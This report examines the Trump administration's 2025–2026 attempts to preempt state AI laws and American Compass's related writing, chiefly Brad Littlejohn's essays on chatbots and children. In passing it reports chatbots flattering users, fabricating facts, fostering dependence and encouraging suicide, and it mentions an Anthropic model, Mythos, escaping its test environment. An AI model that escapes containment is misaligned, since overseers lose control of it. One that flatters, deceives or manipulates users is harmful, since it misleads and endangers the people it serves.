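# American Compass and the federal push to override state AI laws

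## The attempts to override state AI laws, and who American Compass is

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington that Oren Cass founded in 2020. It is sceptical of free trade and of leaving economic outcomes to markets, and it has close ties to senior figures in President Donald Trump's second administration. Since 2025 that administration has tried to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI), first by asking Congress to override their laws and then through an executive order of 11 December 2025.

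States have passed AI laws largely because Congress has not. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated decision systems, California and New York passed safety rules for developers of the most advanced models, and a growing number of states restrict how chatbots interact with children. Republicans are divided over whether the federal government should override such laws. The tech right, the part of Trump's coalition with roots in Silicon Valley, favours light regulation of technology. Some populists and Republican governors regard the White House's approach as a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*. American Compass sides with the populists on economic questions, though it has published little on this dispute.

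### Federal preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution places federal law above state law, so a state law that conflicts with a valid federal one gives way. Lawyers call this federal preemption. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, either from a conflict between the state law and a federal scheme or from federal rules so pervasive that they occupy a whole field. Even then, the field usually has limits. Bullock (2025) pointed out in *AI Federalism* that courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants but left many other state laws about those plants in force.

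Charlie Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that a president can use an executive order to announce policy and direct federal officials, but generally cannot use one to displace state law. A federal agency can displace state law only where Congress has given it authority, expressly or by implication, to regulate the subject and override inconsistent state rules. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so agencies have to look for that authority in older laws on other subjects.

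### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first attempt went through Congress, which plainly has the power to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the moratorium, a ten-year bar on states and municipalities enforcing virtually any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. As opposition grew, its backers renamed it a "temporary pause", cut the term to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that apply to AI only as they apply to other technologies. They also tied the measure to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for extending internet networks, so that only states taking a share of $500 million in new BEAD money would have put their funding at risk. The Senate still voted 99–1 to strike the provision.

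Bullock considers the moratorium unprecedented because it would have removed a very broad category of state law without replacing it. Congress has deregulated by preemption before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but it left in place their rules on airport zoning, airlines' liability for damaged luggage and much else, and it came after decades of experience with air travel. Bullock concedes that premature state rules can lock an industry into a bad path, but he thinks the worry is speculative so far, since the state AI laws in force in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers.

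Republicans in Congress tried again on 20 November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. That attempt also failed, despite what Axios described as intense pressure from Trump, the White House and the technology industry. A draft executive order had leaked on 19 November. Trump signed the order on 11 December, after populist Republicans brought two alternative drafts to the White House that week without success. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, blamed David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Bannon said Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president about preemption.

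### The mechanisms of the December 2025 order

The Federal Register published the order as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening section rests mainly on the patchwork argument, the claim that differing state rules make compliance too costly and slow down AI development. It also objects that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It singles out only Colorado's law. The rest of the order gives six sets of instructions.

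**Lawsuits.** The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It suggests arguing that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations already preempt them. Bullock, writing about the leaked draft, thought both arguments weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive a commerce challenge unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state business. Advocates of preemption prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a challenge when the burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. To win under *Pike*, a challenger would have to persuade a judge that a safety law does little for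 safety, even though the legislature that passed it judged otherwise. On the second argument, few existing federal regulations could preempt state AI laws.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the evaluation had to include laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

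**Broadband money.** By the same date, Commerce had to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Those funds were estimated at more than $21 billion. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants, including a binding promise from the state not to enforce its law. Bullock judged these funding conditions the part of the order most likely to change what states do, since the prospect of years of delay could deter a legislature even if the state would eventually win in court. The pressure is greater on small, rural and mostly conservative states, which need broadband grants, than on California and New York, which can afford to go without. He made no firm prediction about whether the conditions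 were legal. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island had struck down immigration conditions that the Transportation Department attached to its grants, finding that they exceeded the department's statutory authority, were arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. States could raise the same three objections to the AI conditions.

**The Federal Communications Commission (FCC).** Within 90 days after the Commerce list is published, the FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the FCC's powers cover telecommunications and information services, and under existing precedent AI systems are neither. Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, called the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

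Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. Such a statement generally can't override state law by itself, but a company fighting a state law could cite it in court.

**Legislation.** Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The order's only exemptions are in section 8(b), which bars the recommendation from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

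The exemptions therefore limit what the White House may ask of Congress, but they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That is a political assurance, and the text of the order contains no such limit on enforcement.

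### Results by December 2026

Four days after the signing, *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) described the order as essentially a list of tasks for agencies, with effects that would depend on Congress and slow litigation. A year later, that reading holds up well.

The Justice Department set up its task force on time, through a memo dated 9 January (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). This task force is separate from the department's newer one on the misuse of AI, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) covered in November. Most of the other deadlines slipped. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that agencies had not completed, or at least not announced, three of the steps due on 11 March, including the Commerce list. Later coverage of the order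 gives no sign that the list has appeared. This delay matters more than the others because the broadband penalty applies to states on the list and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication.

The broadband threat has therefore not been carried out. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance in March, saying it needed time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it assigned part of the remaining $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service, and according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, it had no immediate plans to issue more guidance. Keith (2026) wrote in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were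 still waiting at the end of that month to learn how they could use all of the money.

In court, the administration has so far joined cases brought by others. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to intervene later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the law breaches the Equal Protection Clause because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting discrimination that advances "diversity", an argument that has little to do with preemption. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ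 Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. No ruling had come by 14 May, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says the new law drops important safety and testing requirements.

Federal pressure may have hastened the rewrite but did not start it. The state had already delayed the act and was working on amendments before Trump signed the order. Polis, a Democrat, had been criticising the law for some time and had even supported broad federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

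The second case tests the White House's assurance about protective laws. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" technology, which turns pictures of people into sexual images, by a near-unanimous vote in both chambers. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party, and cited the December 2025 order. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the department's objection that the ban would cover a generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", which federal law does not cover. That objection to the drafting may be fair, but the ban protects children among others, and the exemption in section 8(b) did not keep the department out of the case.

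In July, nearly four months late, the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's counts as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's act as its example, though Polis had signed the replacement nearly seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, made the same objection and added that the statement would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough.

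States have kept legislating. By June they had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some of them from Republicans, though ABC News noted that lawmakers had moved from sweeping measures to narrower ones. The Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously to send the governor a bill that follows the California and New York safety laws and adds an independent audit of whether developers keep to their own safety policies. State attorneys general have also used older laws. On 14 October, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight of them sued OpenAI under statutes against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Such suits rely on general consumer law, which even the later drafts of the moratorium would have exempted.

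Only Congress could settle the matter, and it has not. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. Breaking the bill's safety requirements would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported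 that AI safety groups immediately opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling".

Obernolte and Trahan have since moved to a bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but would preserve general law, protections for minors, state procurement and rules for those who deploy or use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would stand. This is far from what the White House sought in 2025. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observed that,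 at the end of November 2026, none of the main federal attempts of the past year had taken the form of a statute.

### American Compass

Cass was domestic policy director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign before he became one of the best-known critics of his party's free-market economics. American Compass says its mission is to restore an economic consensus built on family, community and industry, in place of "growth for its own sake". In practice, it has supported a 10 per cent global tariff, an end to permanent normal trade relations with China, federal help for manufacturing and a friendlier conservative attitude to organised labour. It is unusual among conservative institutions; for example, the Teamsters union and the asset manager BlackRock both sponsored its fifth-anniversary gala. In January 2025 it launched a magazine, Commonplace, which Cass presented as a meeting place for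 the factions of the American right and for outsiders willing to argue with them. Commonplace has at times published conflicting views on the same subject, so its articles reflect their authors' opinions and not necessarily the organisation's.

American Compass has unusually direct political ties. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts roughly three dozen people from its network, including its staff, board and membership group, who took high-ranking posts early in the administration. They went to the Treasury, Justice and Commerce departments, the FCC, the FTC, the vice president's office and the White House science and technology office, among others. Several of those bodies have duties under the December 2025 order. American Compass made the count itself, and the count does not show that any of these people worked on AI preemption or shared a view of it.

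Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke at the anniversary gala in June 2025, Vance in a conversation with Cass about the future of the conservative movement. Commonplace has published remarks by Vance, and Rubio, while still a senator, wrote an essay that American Compass later included in its anthology *The New Conservatives*. Jacob Reses, formerly Vance's chief of staff, and Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, are now distinguished fellows at American Compass. The speakers at the 2026 gala were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who spoke about the questions raised by AI.

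American Compass works less on technology than on trade or industry. In 2025 it formed a Tech Policy Caucus among its members, held a dinner on whether AI is a friend or foe of the American worker, and organised a summit on age verification with the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation. Commonplace also ran an article by Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, on the danger that large technology companies pose to children. A year later, the FTC proposed to treat laws like Colorado's as preempted. Outside advisers such as Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center and Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project contribute to American Compass's research and policy proposals on technology, but they speak only for themselves when they write about state AI laws elsewhere.

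## What American Compass has said about state authority and the technology industry

### The published record

American Compass appears to have taken no formal position on the moratorium or on the December 2025 order. It published its annual report for 2025 three months after Trump signed the order, and the technology chapter mentions neither the order nor the moratorium. The titles it added to its online library between September 2025 and early 2026 cover chip exports, classroom software and AI's effect on work, but none is about preemption.

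Cass, executive director Abigail Ball and policy director Chris Griswold do not appear to have commented on the question either, although all three have had opportunities to. Cass testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on winning the "AI arms race" on 14 January 2026, about a month after the order. Ball wrote in the New York Post about how workers and policymakers could respond as AI moves into white-collar jobs. In American Compass' *What AI Might Mean for Workers*, Cass and Griswold discussed the labour market with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The conversation is part of American Compass' *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), a collection that includes essays on collective bargaining, wages and ownership. Judging by their titles, the essays focus more on the balance of power between workers and employers than on the balance between Washington and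 the states.

The magazine Commonplace also has no obvious article on the moratorium or the order, but it ran more than 200 pieces in its first year, so a passing remark would be easy to miss.

Outside advisers have said more about AI regulation, but not on the organisation's behalf. American Compass' *Our Mission* page lists 28 of them, most with jobs at other institutions. Michael Toscano, who advises on family policy, runs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a research group on marriage and family life. Joel Thayer, a telecommunications lawyer who advises on technology, is president of the Digital Progress Institute and a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) for the Washington Examiner as a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. In it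 he attacked the libertarian "do nothing" approach to AI and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, without saying whether Congress or the states should write them.

That leaves Brad Littlejohn, the director of programs and education, as the one member of staff with a body of work on the subject.

### Littlejohn's essay on the moratorium

Littlejohn discussed the moratorium in *Beyond Safetyism*, an essay that American Affairs published online on 20 August 2025, about seven weeks after the Senate vote. It is unclear whether he worked for American Compass at the time. He was a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center from 2022 to 2025 and then joined American Compass, according to his biography, which does not give the month. The editor of American Affairs, Julius Krein, is now a distinguished fellow at American Compass, which had no evident part in the essay.

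Littlejohn saw the moratorium as a project of the tech right that social conservatives and defenders of states' rights stopped. He wondered how it had got so far when the younger, more populist right had become so suspicious of large technology companies. He blamed a reaction against what he called "safetyism", the caution that many conservatives associate with the pandemic and with President Joe Biden. After Biden issued an executive order on AI, they saw any call to regulate the technology as another example of that caution.

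Littlejohn thinks that people who warned about AI made this worse. Talk of human extinction reminded conservatives of climate activism, and rules against algorithmic bias looked to them like progressive ideology written into software. Forecasts that earlier technologies would cause mass unemployment had often been wrong. Littlejohn does not dismiss extinction or job losses, but he considers them too speculative to persuade legislators to act, and he proposes starting with four kinds of harm that people can already observe.

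The first risk is educational. Students have chatbots write their essays, and professors who object get little support from administrators afraid of litigation. Littlejohn regards this as a public problem because democracy depends on citizens who have learned to deliberate. The "epistemological" risk he describes is that models invent facts and citations, and tailor their answers to the user because companies that profit from engagement want to keep the conversation going. The emotional risk is dependence. He cites a *Harvard Business Review* study that found "therapy and companionship" to be the leading use of generative AI, and the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself to be with his AI girlfriend. He sees the ethical risk as partly that people who get used to bullying a humanlike machine may become more callous towards each other, and partly that nobody is clearly answerable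 when a chatbot talks someone into suicide.

He then separates what a model can do from how a company presents it. He suggests that a highly intelligent system could take typed commands through a screen as bare as MS-DOS, the text-based operating system of early personal computers, and reply in a robotic voice. Companies instead build assistants that flatter and sound human, because that keeps people using them. If most of the four risks come from the interface, lawmakers can restrict it without slowing research on medicine or industrial robots.

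The distinction works well for emotional dependence but less well for education, since a terse, charmless program could still write a student's essay. Littlejohn answers that asking a chatbot for help feels like asking a friend, so students don't notice that they are cheating. That may explain some cheating, but hardly the cheating that students do knowingly.

Littlejohn proposes age-gating. A minor would need the consent and supervision of a parent, or of a teacher in class, to use a chatbot, an image or video generator, or a writing tool such as Grammarly. The restriction would cover a mathematics program with a tutor that converses in ordinary language, but not one that only adjusts its exercises to the pupil. Companies could have the restriction loosened for a product by showing that they had designed it for children. Littlejohn compares this to the rules on cars, guns, alcohol and tobacco,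 and points out that the industry already accepts the principle in its stated policies. OpenAI's help page said at the time that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13 and that older minors needed a parent's permission, but signing up took around twenty seconds and involved no check of either condition.

He calls the proposal modest and lists problems it would not address: rogue models, terrorists with biological weapons, lost jobs, unfair automated decisions and adults who spend heavily on AI girlfriends. People around American Compass differ in how they rank these dangers. Nine months later, Thayer opened his argument in the Washington Examiner with national security and Mythos, an Anthropic model that had escaped its test environment, before turning to children.

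In the American Affairs essay, Littlejohn judges state laws by their content and never argues that states have a better claim than Congress to regulate AI. He criticises Colorado for requiring companies to assess the impact of algorithms they use in important hiring and advertising decisions. He writes that the prospect of states "hardcoding AI to observe progressive pieties" rightly alarms most conservatives, a complaint close to the one about ideological bias in the December 2025 order. But he welcomes state laws that require age checks or parental consent for social media and app downloads, and expects that lawmakers could extend them to AI fairly easily.

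### The turn to Congress

Since then, the specific measures Littlejohn has promoted have been federal. Later in 2025, he and Sam Hiner, head of the Young People's Alliance, wrote *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China* for the Institute for Family Studies in support of Senator Hawley's GUARD Act. The bill would require chatbot providers to verify their users' ages and would forbid them to offer AI companions to minors. Littlejohn and Hiner read the ban as covering the version of ChatGPT available at the time. Any chatbot still open to minors would have to drop the humanlike features that encourage dependence, and companies would face criminal penalties if it produced sexual material for minors or encouraged suicide.

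The GUARD Act adopts the distinction between capabilities and interface, but it is stricter than the essay's age gate, under which a parent could allow a child access. As the two men describe the bill, a company could not offer an AI companion to a minor at all. They don't discuss what should happen to state chatbot laws if the bill passes.

*Age-Gating for Contract, not Content* (Littlejohn, 2026) extended the argument from AI to apps in general. American Compass published this policy brief under Littlejohn's name in May 2026, and it is the nearest thing to an institutional proposal on the subject. It begins with the age checks that courts have accepted. Louisiana was the first state to require them on pornographic websites, some two dozen others followed, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Nine states also passed laws to keep minors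 off social media, but judges quickly blocked nearly all of them. The judges tended to see these laws as restrictions on lawful speech, so they applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

Littlejohn uses contract law to get around this problem. Anyone who opens an account agrees to terms of service. Even when the app is free, the user hands over personal data, which the company turns into money; he cites Instagram's estimate that a teenage user is worth $270 over a lifetime. Each side therefore gives something of value, as the common law requires for a contract. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, so businesses such as banks ask for a parent's consent. Littlejohn argues that a law requiring the same consent before a child accepts an app's terms regulates a commercial transaction, not the app's content, and should therefore face an easier test in court.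 He draws on Thayer, who had argued in a Harvard law journal that sellers are generally expected to know whether they are dealing with a minor.

The argument has a gap, because the old doctrine lets a child out of a contract afterwards but doesn't forbid a company to make one. A law that demands consent in advance goes further, and its defenders would still have to persuade judges that it is not really about speech. The first attempt failed when Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, blocked that state's app-store law because its exemptions, such as one for apps that give access to public services, made it look like a regulation of content. Littlejohn, who expected Texas to win its appeal, objects that Pitman barely addressed the contract rationale. He also notes that the federal bill has no such exemptions.

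That bill is the App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced in May 2025. It would require Apple and Google to record each user's age group, link everyone under 18 to a parent's account, show clear age ratings, and get a parent's consent for every download or purchase. Littlejohn wants Congress to pass it "in its current form". He also wants Congress to rewrite the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and apply it to AI companies that train their systems on children's data. The PDF of the brief proposes raising the age to 18, while American Compass's web version proposes "at least 16 (ideally 18)".

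Littlejohn does not explain why Congress should act instead of the states. Some practical reasons are that only Congress can amend the 1998 act and that the same two companies run the dominant app stores in every state. Utah, Texas and Louisiana had already passed versions of the app-store law, and he treats those laws as forerunners of the federal bill.

He doesn't ask Congress to preempt state law, and he doesn't clearly ask for a federal floor. When he writes that the app-store bill would set "a critical new baseline", he means that it would bring the digital world closer to the rules that already protect children offline. He leaves open whether states could add stricter rules. Anyone who wants the bill passed as it stands also accepts whatever it provides about state law, which he does not discuss in the brief.

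### The criticism of the industry

Littlejohn bases his case for regulation on his view of how technology companies make money. He argues in American Affairs that the federal government paid for and supervised nearly all major work on nuclear energy during the Cold War, but now lacks the funds and public trust to do the same for AI. It has therefore left the work to private companies in the hope that profit will be "a reasonable proxy for the national interest". He thinks this hope is mistaken, because companies look for the easiest money. For 25 years the largest technology firms have found it in the attention economy, the business of keeping people on their screens, using techniques he compares to those of video gambling. He expects AI companies to do the same because they have data centres to pay for and investors to repay.

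The example in the article on the GUARD Act is Meta, which spent $14.3 billion to bring in much of the team at Scale AI, an AI data company. Littlejohn and Hiner complain that such talented people work on companion chatbots when they could work on medicine or defence. The criticism applies better to Meta, which makes its money from advertising, than to developers that sell mainly to businesses, which the American Affairs essay barely discusses.

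American Compass shares Littlejohn's distrust of unguided profit. One of its stated aims is "channeling the pursuit of profit toward the nation's liberty and prosperity". This general principle is compatible with many kinds of AI rules, whether state or federal.

Littlejohn also sees the industry's talk of defeating China as a hypocritical new justification for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to release products without asking anyone first, which he says Silicon Valley has long wanted. Writing for the Institute for Family Studies, he and Hiner said that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had used a version of the China argument to defend the moratorium and that "many tech lobbyists" were still repeating it.

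Littlejohn says little about lobbying. In the 2026 brief he adds that Apple and Google support a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act, which would make most of the mandatory rules voluntary and accept children's word about their age. He thinks companies that want to police themselves should first show some interest in doing so. He gives no figures for lobbying spending and does not claim that any particular company wrote or paid for the moratorium.

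### Whether this is an argument about federalism

A conservative could oppose the moratorium because it took power from the states, or because it would have left AI almost unregulated. People often conflated these objections in the debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the confusion to the original text, which included no federal replacement for state laws.

The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* openly objected that the moratorium violated "federalist principles" and argued that AI changes too fast for a single solution from above. Littlejohn has written nothing comparable. He names states' rights advocates among the people who defeated the moratorium, but his own arguments concern children and the companies that profit from them. His support for the GUARD Act and the app-store bill suggests that he would be content with federal protection if Congress provided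 it. On the evidence so far, he objects more to the lack of rules than to the loss of state power.

Supporters of preemption dispute the conservative appeal to state authority. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* argued that a vote against the moratorium was a vote "to empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville", because companies will build their products to suit the strictest large state. Republicans had accepted this reasoning for cars when they voted to overturn the waiver that let California set its own emissions standards. On this account, conservatives who support Texas's age checks but oppose Colorado's bias rules are choosing the laws they like rather than applying a consistent principle of federalism.

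This description of Littlejohn is fair, but it does little to weaken his position, since he never claimed to have such a theory. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to cite him in defence of state authority in general. Digital Liberty's other argument, that "either Congress sets the standards or California will", is weaker, because under the moratorium Congress would have set no standards, and both Tennessee and California would have lost the power to enforce their AI laws.

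The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, supports preemption on the grounds that the Constitution was designed to create a single national market and that disruptive innovation can flourish only under "decentralized market forces". Littlejohn could accept the first argument, since he already wants national rules for app stores. The second relies on the faith in markets that American Compass was founded to oppose.

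His published arguments are therefore compatible with some kinds of preemption. A federal law that overrode rules like Colorado's but kept or strengthened protections for children would give him most of what he has asked for. In the summer of 2026, the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee appeared to be exploring such a compromise, according to The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026). It would be built around the App Store Accountability Act and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give social media platforms a legal duty of care towards minors. The article argued that federal law should preempt state laws only where the two conflict, so that states could still fill gaps in the federal rules and private lawsuits could continue where they were consistent with federal law.

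## The White House case, and where American Compass disagrees

### David Sacks's role

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when Trump signed the December 2025 order. He left that post in March 2026. He had been a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work, and said in a television interview that his time had run out, according to Reuters. He now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The council's members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

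The council can only advise, but Sacks still has influence with the president. His objections reportedly helped stop an executive order in May, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him Trump's top adviser on AI. Inside the White House, Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, coordinated AI policy for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Sacks's statements since March are therefore good evidence of one influential adviser's views, but they are not official policy.

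### The case for one national rule

Sacks starts from the Constitution. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver the results over national networks. In a post quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), he called this "clearly interstate commerce", the kind of activity the framers meant the federal government to regulate. This is a strong argument for an act of Congress but a much weaker one for an executive order, because states may generally regulate commerce that Congress has left alone. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in MacKenzie's *EO threatens lawsuits, BEAD funding for states that pass AI laws*, called the order's reading of the Commerce Clause "flimsy and overly broad" and predicted that it would fail in court.

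The argument about cost mainly concerns start-ups. The order warns of 50 different regulatory regimes, and the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* agrees that they could unduly burden smaller innovators. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company with ten employees has to work out what each state means by "high-risk" just as a company with ten thousand does, but with far less revenue to pay lawyers.

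Large states also have influence beyond their borders, as Digital Liberty argued about California, and people in Nashville can't vote out a legislator in Sacramento. This argument is probably the best answer to conservatives who defend state authority, because it presents preemption as protection for smaller states.

The complaint about ideological bias is narrower. If a state holds a company responsible whenever its software produces unequal results for different groups, the company may adjust the software until the results match, even where the original output was accurate. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the final order dropped the leaked draft's criticism of California's transparency law for advanced models.

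Sacks's last argument is about China. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation. With a lead that short, even a modest delay would matter.

These arguments support different policies. Even a strict national law would address the concerns about interstate commerce, compliance costs and California's influence. Only the points about bias and China are about what the national law should contain, so Sacks needs them to argue that it should be light.

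### The 2026 framework and the June order

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Under the framework, states should not regulate AI development, unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

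States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over where companies build data centres and over their own use of AI in services such as policing and schools.

The recommendations include some federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws, mostly to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need "age-assurance" (such as parental attestation) and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to model training. It would not create a new federal body to write AI rules, and it would avoid "open-ended liability". For the most advanced models, the White House asks only that national security agencies be able to understand them, plan for the dangers and consult the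 developers. A state safety law that fell under the ban on regulating development would therefore have no comparable federal replacement.

Senator Blackburn's proposed Trump America AI Act is more limited. It would leave all generally applicable state laws in place, and some of its titles include preemption provisions, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

By the summer the administration was also interested in AI models before their release. Trump had planned to sign an order on the subject on 21 May, but called off the ceremony because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive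 order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The order Trump signed on 2 June lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the models can do. Companies need no licence and may decline to take part. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of the May draft. The official White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before deployment.

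Federal policy has moved away from a hands-off approach, but only somewhat. In September, Trump promised not to allow a slowdown and dismissed as a hoax the fear that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. That same week, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would go well beyond his June order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

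Sacks rejected an approval regime. He told CBS News that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic", and he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability to discipline developers. That position is hard to reconcile with his case for national uniformity, because product liability in the United States is mostly state law, developed by state courts. It is also hard to reconcile with the March recommendations, which would stop states from penalising developers for some of the harm that other people do with their models.

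### Whether state laws slow AI development

Neither the White House nor its critics have produced a good measurement of how much state laws slow AI development. Colorado's law, the only one the December 2025 order names, is a poor example because the state replaced it before it took effect. Companies may have spent money preparing for it, but it cannot have slowed AI development through enforcement.

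California's safety law, in force since January 2026, is a better test. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to support the argument about start-ups. American developers have continued to release more capable models since it took effect, though nobody can know whether the law slowed them. Their progress is consistent with Bullock's assessment in late 2025 that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers.

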